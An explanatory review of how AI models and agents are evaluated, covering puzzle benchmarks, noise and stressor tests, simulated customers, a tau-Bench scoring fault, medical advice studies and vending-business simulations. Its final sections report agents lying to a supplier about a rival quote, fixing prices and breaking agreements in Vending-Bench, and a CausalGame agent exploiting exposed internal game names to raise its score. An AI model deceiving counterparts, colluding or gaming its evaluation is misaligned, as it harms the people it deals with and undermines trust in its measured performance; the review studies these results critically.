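Utsho and colleagues conclude that models rely on brittle rules of thumb. They argue that genuine step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while imitation of familiar patterns should collapse abruptly. But they also give the chance of success as the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps. By that formula, a solver that follows the correct procedure but occasionally slips will also collapse abruptly, at least on puzzles whose solutions lengthen as fast as Tower of Hanoi's, so the shape of the decline can't distinguish the two kinds of solver.

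The study counts an answer as a "collapse" if it is incomplete or the scoring program can't read it, which again raises the question of output limits. GPT-5 Pro, the best model overall, failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi but solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth. A satisfiability answer needs only one value per variable, whereas a Tower of Hanoi answer roughly doubles in length with each added disk. The length of the answer may therefore have lowered GPT-5 Pro's score on Tower of Hanoi even where its reasoning was sound.

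The Sudoku results are harder to believe. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even the first level, which Utsho and colleagues intended as a simple check of rules and formatting. The prompt represented the grid as a string of 81 characters, so a single misplaced character would make an otherwise correct solution fail.

Scoring programs for puzzles can also be too lenient if they implement the puzzle's exact rules incorrectly. In Checker Jumping, a checker may jump only over one of the other colour. The program that Utsho and colleagues describe tests only whether there is a checker in between, so it would accept an illegal jump over one of the same colour.

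### When a high score misleads

The puzzle with 100 pairs shows how a simple pattern can earn a high score. A model can also succeed on one attempt at a task it doesn't reliably solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

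The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they got at least one answer right in every group of close variants. But when a group counted only if the model was right consistently, across variants and repeated tries, these five averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%. Some of the weaker models dropped far more, and the largest gap between occasional and consistent success was 80 percentage points.

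Some loss is unavoidable under the stricter rule. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its answers are independent, it will get four out of four correct only 89% of the time. The drop to 86% is therefore not evidence that the best models are especially unstable, but it shows how much a single-try score can overstate reliability when a task needs several correct answers in a row.

These figures don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs may still have reasoned correctly from its count.

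Familiarity may also produce false success, since a model might solve a problem by recalling how such situations usually turn out, without applying the rules it was given. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a football shootout in which each team takes five shots. The model reads a commentary and names the winner. In some versions a team scores by missing the net, the lowest score wins, or the players shoot a net into a ball. The altered games need no more steps than the ordinary one, only some counting and a comparison.

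If a model ignored the rule that misses score, it would name the wrong team in every game except a draw. Each shot in the commentary is equally likely to hit or miss, so about a quarter of games are drawn, and such a model would score about 25%. The models without a reasoning phase averaged around 90%, and the reasoning models scored 100%. Both kinds of model therefore mostly followed the altered rules, though those without a reasoning phase made more mistakes when the rules changed.

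This is weak evidence that familiarity inflates scores. The reasoning models were already old in 2026 and had no trouble. The test is very easy, so it can't show whether an unfamiliar rule would cause errors in a long problem, where a model has to retain the rule through many steps.

Albright and colleagues also report that showing models three solved examples lowered their scores. But they took the questions for this condition from the half that models had found hardest without examples. The harder questions may explain the lower scores, so the comparison doesn't show that the examples caused them.

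### From a puzzle score to "reasoning"

Part of the dispute over the Apple study is about what "reasoning" means, so researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the models can reason. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps from the starting state to the goal. By this definition, a ten-line program that prints the moves for Tower of Hanoi reasons perfectly, while a model that writes the program but makes a mistake when listing the moves itself does not. Lawsen counts the ability to write the program as evidence of intact reasoning, but Shojaee and colleagues think a model can use a tool successfully without understanding the problem.

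Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that many either don't define the ability they are meant to measure or use a disputed definition. A better scoring program wouldn't fix these benchmarks, because nobody has settled what a correct score would be evidence of.

Freiesleben's standard is that a score should rise and fall with related abilities. If Tower of Hanoi scores measured a general ability to plan, a model that did well on them should also do well on other planning puzzles of similar difficulty. When a model fails, giving it the procedure should help if it had trouble finding a plan, and allowing a shorter answer should help if it had trouble writing the plan out.

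The puzzle results fit such predictions poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further in Tower of Hanoi than in River Crossing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed Tower of Hanoi with eight disks but solved River Crossing with 100 pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model in the nine-puzzle study to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube, yet it failed early on several other puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues advise against comparing difficulty between puzzles and acknowledge that their four puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning in general.

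The evidence does support the narrower claim that the models of 2025 made errors well before they ran out of space when they had to write out a long sequence of exact moves without running code. They also made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. To connect this to a broader ability, researchers would have to show that the same models make similar errors in other long, exact tasks, such as updating a stock list through several hundred deliveries, and that models that do better at the puzzles also do better at those tasks.

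## What happens when noise and change are put back?

A stock list would test something that a puzzle doesn't, because delivery notes contain mistakes and the stock can change while the model works. Several research groups have put such conditions back into controlled environments, usually by adding faults at a rate they choose. Scores usually fall, but it is harder to show which fault caused the drop and whether a model would meet the same faults in real use.

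### A grid with four kinds of trouble

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, criticise tests with a "clean interface", where the rules are known and stable, the tools are reliable, and success means reaching one explicit goal. Their alternative is also a controlled environment, a gridworld in which an agent must collect three key fragments and open a door before it runs out of steps. The agent can move, interact with the tile in front of it, scan a wider area for one step, or measure nearby hidden tiles to reveal them. Every action except moving uses energy.

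The game has four *stressors*, or conditions that make the task harder, and the experimenter can adjust each one:

| Stressor | What happens | Setting in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rules and partial view | The agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, and some tiles stay hidden until it measures them | Up to 20% hidden tiles |
| Changing environment | "Weather" alters energy use and the reliability of actions, hazards spread, and the agent jumps to a fixed tile | Weather shift every 25 steps, jump every 50 |
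| Noisy signals | The agent misreads tiles, and some moves fail | Up to 20% misreadings and 10% failed moves |
| Drift in the agent's abilities | Moves fail more often, or scanning costs more | Every 100 steps |

The hidden rule determines what a special "rule tile" becomes when the agent interacts with it. If the agent's energy is high, the tile becomes a key fragment half the time. If the agent's energy is low and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard. Otherwise it becomes empty. The prompt lists these outcomes but not what determines them.

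Five models played 50 random maps of each size with all four stressors active. The table shows the share of games each model won and, in brackets, the average number of steps in those wins.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
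| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3 ran without a reasoning phase, and the prompt allowed it to write only an action, so its single win in 150 games is weak evidence about how well it reasons. Newer models have since replaced all five.

### How much of this could be chance?

A score of 48% in 50 games is consistent with true success rates from about 34% to 62% (the 95% confidence interval). Gemini 3 Pro leads on the smallest grid and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle one, each by a single game, which is weak evidence for the point Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise, that the best model changes with the size of the grid. The largest gap between the four stronger models is 42% against 22%. That would be borderline evidence of a real difference if it were the only comparison, but the table contains 18 of them.

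The paper also reports that all the stronger models get worse as the grid grows, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro won more games on the largest grid than on the middle one. Together, the four models won 45% of their games on the smallest grid, 33% on the middle one and 31.5% on the largest. The smallest grid was probably easier, but there is almost no evidence that the largest was harder than the middle one.

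One stressor, drift in the agent's abilities, rarely occurred in successful games, because it starts at step 100 and the four stronger models' wins took 23 to 85 steps on average. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini's average win also ended before the first weather shift. The main table has no results for the same maps with every stressor turned off, so it doesn't show how much the stressors lowered the scores.

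GPT-5 mini had the shortest wins, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest on this basis that it partly inferred an unstated goal of saving steps. However, a model that wins only on easy maps will also have short wins. The prompt also contained a hint, since it included the statements that finishing was not the models' only job and that actions have costs.

The ablations varied one factor at a time with all other stressors turned off. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best with moderate noise. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to the fixed tile every 10 steps, but jumps at some longer intervals hurt its performance. GPT-5 mini did poorly with few hidden tiles and much better with many. The paper proposes that moderate noise or disruption can help an agent explore, and that hidden tiles can prompt it to investigate more systematically.

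These results come from only five games per setting. If an agent's true success rate were 60% at every noise level, it would win at most two of five games about a third of the time, and at least four about a third of the time. A graph of such results would have peaks and dips even if noise had no effect.

The result for hidden tiles has another possible explanation. The standard map contains only two of the three key fragments, so the third must come from a rule tile or a hidden tile. On a map with two rule tiles and no hidden tiles, a quarter of the time neither rule tile would produce a fragment, and even a perfect player would lose. Hidden tiles can turn into fragments, so adding more may make the game easier to win.

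The settings also don't come from records of real use. The game misreports individual tiles at random, so looking again will probably help, whereas a wrong delivery date in the mail-order company's database stays wrong however often the agent looks it up.

### Why testing one factor at a time can mislead

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in a clean environment, and a researcher adds noise and shifts separately and together:

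| | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| **No shifts** | 90% | 80% |
| **Shifts** | 80% | 40% |

Each stressor alone lowers the score by 10 points. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 70% when both are present, and multiplying the effects, as in the example of an order with three stages, predicts 71%. The actual score is 40%, which is 30 points below the additive prediction. This gap is an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when the stressors occur together.

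An agent can handle noise by repeating a measurement and trusting the majority, and it can handle change by trusting the latest measurement. When both noise and change are possible, a new reading that contradicts three old ones could be an error or a real change, and the two strategies give opposite answers.

The measured effect of noise also depends on which environment the researcher starts with. Adding noise to the clean environment lowers success by 10 points, but removing it from the environment with both stressors raises success by 40 points. Both are proper ablations, but neither figure alone describes the effect of noise.

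A *full factorial design* avoids this problem by testing every combination of stressors. Four stressors that are each either on or off have 2^4 = 16 combinations, so at 50 games per combination, the design needs 800 games per model and grid size. For Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's five models and three grid sizes, that would be 12,000 games, compared with 750 in their main test. If each stressor had five settings, there would be 5^4 = 625 combinations and 31,250 games per model and grid size.

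The on-or-off design is efficient because every game provides evidence about all four stressors. To estimate the average effect of noise, for example, a researcher can compare 400 games with noise to 400 without. Estimating interactions takes more data. In the two-by-two example, 50 games per cell would give a margin of error of about 22 points, small enough to detect an interaction of 30 points. With five games per cell, the margin would be about 70 points. A researcher could halve the number of games by running eight carefully chosen combinations of the 16, but could then no longer separate some interactions from others.

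There is some evidence that interactions matter in practice. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, found that performance under mixed faults could not be predicted from the more harmful fault alone. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected 0%, 10% or 30% of tool calls at random and found that tasks with more blanks to fill and more decoys were especially sensitive to the failures. The same failure rate may therefore do much more harm in a hard test than in an easy one.

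### Noise in customer-service tasks

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added noise to existing benchmarks instead of building a new world. They used tau2-bench, VitaBench (tasks such as food delivery and travel), and two collections of questions that require several searches. They chose ten types of noise by studying logs of people using agents, looking for problems that were both common and costly. In their examples, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the correct answer is one:

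| Source | Type of noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous | The customer doesn't mention the reservation |
| User | Contradictory | The customer thinks the limit is either one or three |
| User | Redundant | The customer asks the same question twice |
| User | Change of topic | The customer also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Testing the limits | The customer asks whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable |
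| Tool | Failure | The reservation system is unavailable |
| Tool | Incomplete | The reply breaks off and omits the cabin class |
| Tool | Wrong | The reply allows three suitcases in first class |
| Tool | Misleading | A note adds that passengers can often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundant | The reply includes timestamps and log numbers |

Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, which appears from the individual scores to be a relative decline rather than a drop in percentage points. On tau2-bench, the average score was about 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. The two kinds of noise had similar effects on VitaBench, where the average fell from 41% to 33% with user noise and to 32% with tool noise.

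These are some of the tau2-bench results:

| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% |

Qwen3-Max had the best clean score but lost 31 points to tool noise and fell behind GPT-5.2. A buyer who expects unreliable tools might therefore choose a different model than the one with the best clean score.

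Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models are often less robust because they build elaborate explanations around the noise. Tool noise reduced the average score of reasoning models by a larger proportion than that of models without reasoning on the search questions (22% against 18%), but by a smaller proportion on tau2-bench (31% against 38%).

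Failed tool calls lowered scores the most overall. In the retail tasks, they cut GPT-5.2's score from 73% to 35%, while redundant tool output cut it only to 67%. But the most harmful type of noise depends on the task. In the in-store tasks, GPT-4.1's score fell from 59% to 41% when tool calls failed and to 13% when tool output was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues consider contradictions the most harmful type of user noise and say that ambiguity does limited damage. Most of the in-store results fit this, but in the retail tasks, ambiguity lowered the scores of all 17 models more than contradictions did.

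Some of the detailed figures also look unreliable. In the airline tasks, each of the 16 models has the same score with customers who test the limits as it has in the clean version, to a tenth of a percentage point. Separate runs would almost never match so exactly, so that column may repeat the clean results. The same is true of redundant tool output in the in-store tasks. The airline scores with user noise are all multiples of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks run four times. If so, one difficult task could shift a score by eight points.

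The types of noise come from real logs, but a language model wrote the wording, following a prompt that Wang and colleagues refined to lower o3's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The 20.8% decline is therefore closer to a stress-test result than to an estimate of the effect of ordinary noise. It is also unclear how an agent should recognise some of the noise. Nothing in the reply that allows three suitcases shows that the reply is wrong, so an agent would need some other reason to check it. Wang and colleagues leave combinations of noise to future work.

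### Does training with noise help?

Many of the same researchers then trained agents in noisy environments. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes successful behaviour more likely. At most half of the attempts at each task were noisy. When noise lowered the model's success rate by less than five points, the training program made the noise harder and more frequent.

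They trained two open models and tested them on six kinds of task from AgentNoiseBench and the original benchmarks. The table shows simple averages over the six. "Trained without noise" means trained with the same learning method in a clean environment.

| Model | Noisy tasks | Clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Trained without noise | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Trained with noise | 25.9% | 29.9% |
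| Qwen3-32B, before training | 21.5% | 28.7% |
| Trained without noise | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Trained with noise | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Training with noise therefore added about four to five points on noisy tasks and one to two on clean ones, but more noise was not always better. When Chen, Cai and colleagues made every training attempt noisy, Qwen3-8B scored 13% on noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16% after training without noise and 21.5% with the mixed method.

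The training noise was similar to the test noise. Both included customers who were ambiguous or contradicted themselves, and tools that failed or gave incomplete, misleading or redundant replies. The gains may therefore not extend to new kinds of faults. After training, the model also made fewer tool calls in noisy retail tasks, down from 13.9 to 11.4. Chen, Cai and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency. That is probably right if the agent stopped making pointless calls, but the drop would be a problem if the agent stopped checking doubtful replies.

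### When the evidence itself is biased

Random errors tend to cancel out when an agent collects more data, but a biased sample stays biased. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 14 games in which an agent designs drones. The agent can try up to 200 drones in at most ten batches. It then submits one design, and the score is the share of 1,000 drones of that design that survive.

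In one family of games, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. The agent starts with records that have *selection bias* because they include only surviving drones, most of which have damaged antennas. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected so that storms destroy it, even though reinforcing it seems sensible.

A second family has a *hidden confounder*, an unseen cause that creates a misleading pattern. Electromagnetic interference causes drone losses and is stronger in low zones, so drones that fly low are lost more often and altitude seems to be the cause. Chen, Chen and colleagues modelled this on a historical mistake about cholera. The disease came from contaminated water at lower altitudes, so living higher up seemed to protect people.

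The full *CausalGame* paper covers 30 agents, one more than its abstract for the 2026 ICML conference. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 49.0% for submitting the starting design unchanged. The agents' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when the records were a balanced sample instead of survivors only, so selection bias had lowered it by about nine points. Language-model judges gave any credit for explaining the true cause in only 5% to 7% of the sessions, and their agreement on this question was only moderate.

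Chen, Chen and colleagues compare these results with calculated optimum survival rates of 78% to 85%. These rates are not upper limits for every game, since Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% in one version of the antenna game, where the optimum given for that family is about 82%. The low overall averages come mainly from the other games.

CausalGame's lowest scores came in a game meant to test noise, with 20% measurement noise in storms and 5% in clear weather. Its *Leaderboard* lists survival rates of 16% to 31%, against an optimum of about 78%. But the weather also changes before the final test, from 70% storms to 30%, which reverses which antenna design is best. An agent that averaged out the noise perfectly would still choose the wrong antenna. In an interference game with a similar change but no added noise, the nine best agents survived 31% to 35% of the time, compared with 58% to 74% in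 the basic version. The low scores may therefore be due mostly to the change rather than the noise.

The published prompt doesn't mention that conditions will change, and an agent can't learn this from the first-stage data. One agent found out anyway because the software exposed the game's internal name, which contained "env_shift". In the affected trials, access to these names raised survival by 18.5 points on average. Chen, Chen and colleagues removed the names before collecting their main results.

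The biases in CausalGame resemble mistakes that have misled real scientists. The noise levels do not come from any real instrument or laboratory.

### Irrelevant text and corrected answers

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used 474 small games in which a model asks questions to discover something hidden, each at five levels of difficulty. They then changed one condition at a time:

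| Model | Clean | Irrelevant text | History from another game | One answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 70.3% | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 42.8% | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7% | 40.3% | 44.4% | 36.0% |

With 2,370 games per condition, chance would rarely produce differences of more than about three points. The declines with corrected answers are therefore real, but DeepSeek's small decline with irrelevant text may not be. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues gave the games realistic settings without changing the underlying problem, for instance by presenting the points of a network as patients who had been in contact. This lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by three to seven points, depending on the difficulty.

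The corrected answer did the most harm, even though the program announced the correction on the next turn. The models rarely ran out of turns, so lost time doesn't explain it. Fan and colleagues think the models failed to update the conclusions they had already drawn. Formatting errors may also have contributed, since they were far more common than timeouts and the paper doesn't report them by condition.

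The irrelevant text consisted of stray sentences and meaningless strings of characters, which are probably easier to recognise as noise than a plausible but outdated email. In real work, corrections often come much later and unannounced. A model that struggles with an immediate, explicit correction seems unlikely to do better with these later ones.

### Invented faults and recorded faults

Other researchers have tried to make the faults more realistic. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) collected them from problems that programmers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. In one type, a tool reports success without changing anything, which can leave an agent clicking the same button repeatedly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a real file system, database and local web server, so an agent that tries to use a locked database gets a real error message. Both approaches improve on invented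 messages, but neither shows how often each fault occurs in practice.

How often errors occur matters as much as how they are worded. *Bench2Robust* (2026) makes 40% of tool calls faulty by default, and describes this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates. In live systems, errors occur at realistic rates automatically. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the benchmark MCP-Atlas runs agents on production servers that impose real usage limits and return data in unexpected formats. But the experimenter can't make such a server fail at the same moment for two different models.

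A company could instead count the faults in its own logs and weight test results by how often each fault occurs. But if noise and shifts interact as in the two-by-two example, results from testing each fault alone would still overstate how well the agent copes when both occur in the same order.

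## What changes when other people and agents are present?

An experimenter can set how often a faulty tool fails, but customers and competitors react to what a model does. Their reactions partly determine the model's score and so confound the evaluation. Louapre's version of Eleusis avoids this problem by having only one player, but most work in a company involves other people.

Suppose two models order chairs for the mail-order company. Model A accepts a supplier's first quote. Model B always collects other quotes first, and the delay costs the company some money. The table shows how much each model saves per order, compared with the catalogue price:

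| | Supplier quotes honestly | Supplier inflates its first quote |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, accepts the first quote | $300 | $100 |
| Model B, compares quotes | $200 | $200 |

Model A saves more with honest suppliers, and model B saves more with the others. If the two kinds of supplier are equally common, both models save $200 on average, so which model saves more overall depends on the mix of suppliers in the test.

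Suppliers also learn from earlier orders. Suppose a supplier quotes honestly for two orders, then notices that model A never compares quotes and starts inflating its own. In a test that stops after two orders, model A saves $600 and model B saves $400. Over ten orders, model A saves $1,400 and model B saves $2,000. A researcher who replays the third order with a different opening message can't assume that the supplier would have given the same answers.

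### Simulated customers

Tests of customer service usually rely on simulated users, so the choice of simulator can affect the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the 115 retail tasks of tau-Bench, keeping GPT-4o as the agent and changing only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

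With only three runs per simulator, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the nine-point gap is probably real. The gap may exist because Sonnet 4.5 is better at playing a customer or because it saw the tasks in training.

In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) ran a larger experiment in which four agents served customers simulated by six different models. Each pair of agent and simulator attempted 30 retail tasks three times in English and three times in Chinese, for a total of 4,320 episodes. Chen compares results between the two languages but doesn't report separate scores for the six simulators, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of simulator mattered.

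The customer's language made no clear difference to overall success. It did affect how often one of the agents "collapsed", which Chen defines as sending at least five extremely short replies in a row without using a tool. In the retail tasks, this agent collapsed in 6.5% of episodes with English-speaking customers and 13.2% with Chinese-speaking ones. In a second experiment with airline tasks, the pattern reversed, with 9.7% in English and 4.3% in Chinese. A researcher who had tested only retail or only airline tasks would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about language.

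Chen's most important finding is a scoring fault. To grade an episode, tau-Bench records the database as the agent left it, resets the database, carries out the reference solution, and compares the two results. It does not restore the agent's version afterwards. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which never reads the database again after scoring. But Chen's software scored each episode a second time after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Even an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check.

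Chen corrected the scores by replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool outputs exactly, which is good evidence that it was accurate. The correction lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The correction also changed the ranking, because it lowered some agents' scores by 24 points and others' by as much as 34. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place, with 98.0%, to third, with about 64%. Qwen3.7-Plus moved up to first with 73.1%, although its 1.2-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max could be due to chance. The scoring had caused the high success rates, but someone who saw only the original scores might have blamed overly helpful simulated customers.

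### The same tasks with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tau-Bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people, but less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to those four models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions.

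The simulated customers were more forthcoming. A typical person might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulator would supply a full name, an email address, an order number and a date in its first message. They were also wordier and more polite:

| | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |

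Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, since an agent that gets the order number at once doesn't have to ask for it. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one habit. The people were crowd workers playing a role, and some may have misread their instructions or forgotten a detail that a real customer would know, which would also lower the agent's score with people.

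A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate a customer more realistically. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate matched the results with real people. GPT-5 scored 72.4, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

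The people's judgments of which episodes had succeeded also differed from the benchmark's scores. They considered 70.6% of the episodes scored as failures to be successes, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The people may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids.

Seshadri and colleagues' study with people shows that simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. They chose 18 retail tasks that GPT-4o had attempted five times each with a simulated customer, three for each number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. Success rose from 0% to 30.8% on the tasks GPT-4o had always failed with simulated customers,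 and fell from 60% to 39.0% on those where it had succeeded three times.

Task selection may explain part of the rise. An agent that normally succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they seemed. The agent would have done better on those in a second round with the same simulator. Selection doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39.0% as easily, although one unusual task could have a large effect in a group of three.

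A single simulator also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were small enough to be due to chance.

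In programming, simulated users can be hard to recognise. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and judged which was real. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a convincing simulator can still give an agent more or less help than a real user would, so researchers also have to compare how often the agent succeeds with each.

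### Medical advice to the public

The difference between what a model knows and how useful it is to a person can be much larger than in customer service. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they chose.

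| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition identified | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

The people who used the models did no better than those who chose their own sources. The same models identified the conditions almost every time when they read the full descriptions, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the result. The conversation can fail because the person leaves out the symptom that matters, or because the model names the right condition among several and the person picks another.

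Bean, Payne and colleagues also tested the models with simulated patients, and found that neither these conversations nor standard tests of medical knowledge predicted the failures with real people. The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but their scores on medical exams wouldn't show whether they do.

One possible response is to make simulated patients communicate less clearly. *VeriSim* (2026) adds communication problems to what the patient says while keeping the medical facts the same. This lowered the score of Meditron-70B, an open medical model, from 78.4 to 62.8. Human evaluators rated the conversations' realism 4.05 out of 5. But no real patients took part, so nobody knows whether the lower score is closer to what the model would achieve with them.

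### A vending business in simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has had AI agents run roughly the same business with different degrees of exposure to other people and agents. Its first simulation, Vending-Bench, appeared in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the current version, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to take advantage of it. The score is the average over five runs.

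The agent starts with $500. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. A later list by Doroshenko ranks GPT-5.5 third of 35 models, with about $7,500.

This version can show whether a model stays organised over a simulated year, which a short puzzle can't. It can also show some dishonesty, because the model deals with suppliers it could deceive. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so such behaviour may be less common under more ordinary instructions.

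In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can write to one another. They can therefore start price wars, agree on prices and break their agreements, which an agent without competitors cannot do. When Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 competed, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

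A more recent contest involved Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

These results are harder to interpret than those for a single agent. Opus 5 may have made more agreements than the others and so had more to break. Its profit also depended on how much its two competitors relied on its promises. The same behaviour might have earned less against competitors that stopped making deals after the first broken promise. The $11,182 can't be compared directly with the $8,000 that Opus 4.6 earned alone, because the market was different.

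A model can also win without breaking promises. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who complained about a faulty item and Claude Opus 4.7 refunded none, yet GPT-5.5 made more money. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels.

Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs described in June 2025, put a Claude model in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) summarises both phases. In the first, Claude could find suppliers, answer requests, set prices and manage stock, but the shop lost money through an accumulation of mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. The second phase went better, but the shop now had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional agents in new roles. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell which of them helped.

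Real customers did things that the simulations had not included. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock. The reporters had no need to behave like typical customers, but a shop open to the public will have some customers like them.

Futurism contrasts the newsroom failure with Opus 4.6's profits in simulation. The comparison is suggestive, but the newsroom experiment took place before Opus 4.6 came out, so both the model and the customers differed. To separate their effects, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with the same instructions in both places.

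Most of these real shops also have unusual customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. People who work on AI may be more interested in testing an agent than in buying a snack, and they may be more patient with the agent than other customers would be.

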